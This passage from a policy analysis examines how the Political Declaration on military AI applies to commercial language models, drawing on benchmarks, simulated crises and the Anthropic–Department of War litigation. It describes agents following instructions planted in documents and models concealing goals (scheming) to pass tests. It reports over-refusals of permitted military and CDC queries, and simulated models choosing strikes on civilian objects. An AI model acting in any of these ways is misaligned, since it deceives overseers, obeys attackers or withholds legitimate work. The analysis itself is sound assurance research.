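The endorsing states promised to apply the Declaration's measures when "developing, deploying, or using" military AI, so use alone is enough, even if a ministry buys access to a commercial chatbot and changes nothing about the model. One officer might use the chatbot to summarise supply reports and another to draft a plan of attack. Steene and Jenks's examples of military AI include payroll and accounting software, which counts against the objection that an office tool does not become a military capability just because a soldier uses it.

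A better objection rests on the verbs in two of the measures. States should ensure that capabilities "are developed with" methods and data their personnel can audit (F) and "are designed and engineered" for their intended functions (H). Those words fit a ministry that commissions a system, but not one that buys a chatbot after it has been developed. The drafters probably had commissioned systems in mind. Still, this would weaken only F and H. The measures on testing, training and appropriate care would apply to the chatbot as to any other system.

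The commitments are harder to apply when an officer consults a public chatbot on a personal phone. The state has neither bought nor approved the chatbot, so it is difficult to call it one of the state's capabilities, even if its output ends up in an order.

The second case is a model adapted for defence. The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. Another example is Defense Llama, which Scale AI made by further training Meta's Llama 3 for military planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) includes it in a list of American defence contracts.

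There is little doubt that the commitments cover general-purpose frontier models, both the base model and whatever a supplier adds for the ministry. Under measure I, testing covers the whole capability, and an error from the base model does as much harm as one from the adaptation. If the commitments covered only the supplier's additions, they would leave out most of what shaped the model's behaviour. Scale AI, for example, could open its extra training material to defence auditors, but it did not train Llama 3 and may know little about the data behind it.

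The third case is a model with military potential and no military customer. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, together with a programme to use it for defensive cybersecurity. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders, but none of the Declaration's measures applied to Mythos before a defence organisation used it. The National Security Agency began deploying it within weeks, according to news reports cited by the California court. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so a model can move quickly from the third case to the first. By then the developer has made the choices about data and methods that measure F is supposed to open to audit.

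The best argument for coverage in this case comes from REAIM's Blueprint. In paragraph 5, states stress the need to prevent "AI technologies" from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That phrase is not limited to military AI, so it plausibly includes a civilian chatbot that could help someone make a pathogen. In paragraph 6, they call for control and security measures to keep irresponsible actors from acquiring harmful AI capabilities "in the military domain". Even on a generous reading, both paragraphs concern who gets hold of a model and what they do with it, and neither mentions testing, legal review or audit.

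The fourth case is an adversary's use of a model. The best argument for coverage is again the same two paragraphs of the Blueprint. If the adversary has endorsed the Declaration, its own promise applies. The commitments do not apply to an adversary that has not endorsed it, such as China or Russia, and a company whose model that adversary uses has made no promise either.

### Where the clauses strain

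A ministry can write down one task and one set of conditions for the vehicle-marking software, but a general-purpose model has no single task. Measure H could still work if the ministry defined uses for the model, but officers with access would keep finding new uses, and each might seem too small to report.

Testing also becomes harder because the usual method can miss important differences between situations. Testers usually sort possible situations into classes, assume that the system treats everything in a class alike, and try a few examples from each. Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI agent that proposes troop movements. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that is screening the main force, an hour before the attack. A tester who sorted proposals by type would class both as reassignments and might check only the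 first.

Agents also choose some of their own inputs. An agent that searches for documents may find one in which an enemy has planted instructions, and it may follow them. Richard and colleagues point out that checking a document's format does not show that it is safe to read. Testers could not have included the document with the planted instructions, because nobody knew the agent would find it.

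Measure F has a different problem. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued in a memorandum that relying on Claude would force the department to operate a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. The department later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. That concession helped Anthropic, but it is awkward for the United States, which wrote measure F. If all these models are black boxes to the department, its personnel cannot audit how developers made them, and the department has bought such models from at least four companies.

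The records are also split between Anthropic and the department. Anthropic holds the training records but cannot see the department's prompts or its use of the model. The department holds the usage logs, while its testers evaluate a finished product and send feedback to the company. A full audit would need both sets of records, but measure F mentions only the training records.

Measure I is hard to apply to model updates. Its second sentence deals with systems that keep learning in service, and the models Anthropic delivers do not. According to the California court, a deployed Claude model is static, and the company cannot alter it or shut it down. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. This helps testers because each version stays the same while they examine it, but a new version arrives every few months, and results for the old one may not hold for its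 successor. A ministry can keep the version it tested and fall behind, or accept the new one and repeat the tests.

### Tests of language models on military tasks

Researchers have begun to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, on military problems. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on American military rules, drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the armed forces' ethics regulation. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the text of each rule, and people checked every one. The tested models received no examples or special instructions.

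Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The researchers say the results reveal critical gaps, which seems too strong for the best models but fair for the weakest. The test is also fairly easy. In one question, a commander expects an attack to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer restates the proportionality rule. One wrong answer is that the law does not protect such civilians at all. A model could answer this correctly and still misjudge a real attack, where the difficulty is estimating the harm and the military advantage.

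Johns and colleagues also counted refusals as failures. Refusals were rare, but some models declined questions about when troops may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered filters against violent content. A refusal could delay a planning cell at a bad moment. But it may not always be a failure, because declining to advise on a strike the model cannot assess may be sensible.

Drinkall tested language models' conduct rather than their knowledge in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played states and chose military actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects, which humanitarian law forbids, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored possible strikes by the civilian casualties they would cause. The average score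 of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These simulations only loosely resemble the work of a military headquarters. They used off-the-shelf models that stronger ones have since replaced, no officer reviewed the models' choices, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted military systems would behave. With about 30 runs per model, the averages are also rough. But a fourfold difference between models is large enough to matter to a buyer. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. If that is right, replacing one supplier's model with another's should prompt a ministry to carry out a new legal review as well as new tests.

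Other studies use realistic scenarios. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave nine leading models 136 tactical situations from wars since 1945. It found "severe and systemic" gaps and reported that real deployment conditions badly affected tactical decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models managed seven simulated nuclear crises, some of them against a deadline, choosing from a 30-step ladder that runs from concessions to strategic nuclear war. Exercises like this can show how a model tends to behave, but they do not produce an error rate, because experts would disagree about the right move. It is therefore hard to say what passing would mean under measure I.

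Grading is a further weakness. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a model for military tasks that answers in free text, so its developers used another language model, derived from the general-purpose Llama 3.3, to grade the answers. A ministry that relied on such scores would need evidence that the grading model could identify bad military answers.

### Whether commercial models bypass military assurance

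Critics of the military use of commercial models worry that company safety tests will replace the armed forces' own. Johns and colleagues support this concern. They find that the usual safety benchmarks concentrate on civilian harms, such as toxic language and misinformation, and leave out the law and rules that govern military operations. Richard and colleagues also note that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes.

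At least one of these models is tested before armed forces adopt it, contrary to the strongest form of the criticism. The California court found that cloud providers and the Department of War run security tests and independent evaluations before each new Claude model is deployed. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real applications and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations. The public record does not show how thorough they are and includes no pass mark.

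A more modest version of the criticism is probably right. Evaluating a model on sample prompts is different from testing a system with its users, data and equipment. The Department of War aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to test the whole system.

### Testing each application

Defenders of the commitments can reply that nobody needs to test a general-purpose model for everything. A ministry can define an application, such as summarising supply reports, test the model in that role with the people who will use it, and test it again for each new application. Paragraph 15 of the Pathways takes this approach by linking each system to the use cases for which testers have validated it. The approach also fits what many states want. According to Bruun and colleagues, states' replies to the UN Secretary-General asked for rules on the application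 and use of AI, not on the technology itself.

The reply also fits the narrower claims that Richard and colleagues think testers could support as methods mature. One such claim is that software outside the model blocks certain actions whatever the model proposes. Evidence for this claim is especially useful when the model is a black box, because the block does not depend on understanding the model.

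Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, would be a practical test of the approach. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders, and the department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". An evaluator could reasonably ask for separate evidence of how well the agents find relevant intelligence, propose actions and handle planted documents, because a good result on one task would show little about the others.

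One difficulty is the amount of testing. A ministry with 20 applications built on one model, and four new versions of the model a year, has 80 sets of tests to run each year. It could reduce the work by grading the tests according to the harm a failure would cause, as Steene and Jenks recommend. A new version might then need a few hours of automated checks for supply reports and weeks of exercises for targeting.

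Some faults also belong to the model rather than to any one application. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), written for the evaluation company Apollo Research, raises concerns about scheming, in which a model deliberately conceals that its goals differ from those of its developers or users. A test of supply summaries would be unlikely to reveal this, because a model that hides something has most reason to behave well in a test. The paper recommends that the department use its existing test pipelines, starting in controlled environments, to check models for reliability and for whether people can control them. That seems the better arrangement. Testers would examine each version of the model once for faults that would affect every application, and then check each application for its own faults.

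A model's faults can carry over into a new setting, as an example from outside the military shows. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and safeguards from the civilian product led the model to refuse some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission. A short trial with the agency's own staff would probably have found the problem before it mattered.

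### Who sets the limits in practice

States have left these points open, but companies have set some limits themselves through usage policies, the parts of their terms that list what customers may not do with a model. According to Drinkall, OpenAI, Google and Meta had removed their bans on military uses by 2025, and all have contracts with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept two restrictions for its military customers. The dispute over them produced the fullest public account of how a defence ministry and a model developer divide responsibility.

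The policy for the department's platforms was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Safeguards were also weaker on Claude Gov, the defence version. On the commercial version, software can intervene when it detects harmful activity, but on Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The department therefore bears more of the responsibility for safe use with Claude Gov than with the commercial version.

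In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it three days to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

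Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Based on its own training and testing, it believed Claude could not dependably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Measures H and I are meant to resolve this kind of claim, because the Department of War could define such a use, test the model for it and publish a conclusion. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was partly legal, since it thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. NTD's *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it has no plans to use Claude for either purpose.

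The department objected to a supplier having any say. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good argument against letting a company approve operations, but a weaker one against a limit that is written into the contract and that both sides know in advance.

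Two courts have ruled on the department's response, under different laws.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

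The California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. The appeals court found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court read the 2018 law to mean that a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reports.

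Both cases depended partly on whether a buyer can trust a model it did not train, though neither was about the Declaration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Its remaining concern was the company's influence through training. The appeals court accepted that this was enough, because the department needs new versions and cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The California court observed that the department had not explained in the record why its own tests of each new model would miss drift or hidden bias.

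This creates a dilemma for the department on measure I. If its tests can reveal how a new version behaves, the risk from Anthropic's training was manageable. If they cannot, the department has the same problem with the models that replace Claude, because their developers also control the training. The other suppliers' acceptance of the department's terms is not evidence that their models work, even if it leads the department to trust them more.

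The clause on lawful uses also bears on measure H. Anthropic's usage policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". This comes close to a well-defined use, defined by exclusion, because the supplier names the conditions in which nobody should rely on the product. A contract for any lawful use has no such limit. It does not breach the Declaration by itself, since the department can still define and test each use internally. But it removes a public limit, and any replacement will probably be in documents that outsiders cannot read.

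National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, after the appeals court's ruling, the department could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. Suppliers can still tell a ministry that a model is unreliable for some task, but they may now hesitate to bar that use as a condition of sale.

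Company policies, however, are not a substitute for the commitments. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiation, and its competitors removed theirs when the market changed. A company can revise its terms more easily than a government can abandon a political promise, and it owes the endorsing states no explanation. Judge Lin of the California court wrote in an earlier ruling that who should decide which uses are safe is a "public policy question". The endorsing states had answered it in 2023, when they promised to do the testing themselves.

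### Civilian and military AI at the United Nations

The United Nations handles military and non-military AI separately, even though some models serve both civilians and soldiers. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Bruun and colleagues report that the mandates of both cover only non-military uses. The military track so far consists mainly of the resolutions led by the Netherlands and South Korea and the exchanges in Geneva.

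A general-purpose model can have both civilian and military uses. The scientific panel can study the model's capabilities and risks but not what an army does with it. Diplomats in the military track can discuss the army's use but have no scientific body of their own to examine the model. No one is clearly responsible for the move from civilian to military use, such as when an intelligence agency adopts a civilian cybersecurity model.

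Keeping military uses out of the two civilian bodies has a diplomatic advantage. The General Assembly adopted the terms for those bodies without a vote, whereas five states, including Russia and the United States, voted against Resolution 80/58 on military AI. Including military uses might have prevented the bodies' creation. The panel's findings could still help defence ministries indirectly, because a model's tendency to invent facts does not depend on who uses it.

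### Settling the scope

Endorsing states could resolve the first two cases by agreement. They pledged in the Declaration to refine its measures, so they could define a military AI capability as a particular version of a model in a particular application, and expect test evidence for that combination. This would make measure H workable for commercial models and make it clear when a ministry had moved a model into a new role without new tests.

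Whether this is practical for ministries depends on how much test results change between versions, which nobody has shown publicly for a military application. A ministry could find out by running the same tests on each new version for a year in two applications, such as summarizing supplies and checking proposed targets against a list of protected sites. If the error rates stayed within a set limit, a short check after each update would be defensible. If they varied about as much as the results for Drinkall's three models, the department's 30-day target would be too short for rigorous testing of anything that affects a strike. The outcome is hard to guess, because versions from a single company may well differ less than models from three companies.

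For audit, a supplier would need to let cleared defence personnel examine one model's training data and methods. The auditors could then report whether this helped them predict the model's failures. It might not, since even the developers cannot interpret the internal workings of frontier models, as Richard and colleagues point out. If full access to the development records made little difference, measure F would focus on the wrong documents for this technology, and states would do better to concentrate on logs of what each system did in service.

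The third case needs a political decision, because no experiment can determine whether states should make promises about models that no army uses. Most governments would probably resist a general duty to test civilian products for military risks, and the Blueprint already warns against restricting access for other purposes. As a smaller step, defence ministries could ask a developer for a model's test results and known failures before its first military use, and the developer would have to answer only if it wanted the sale.
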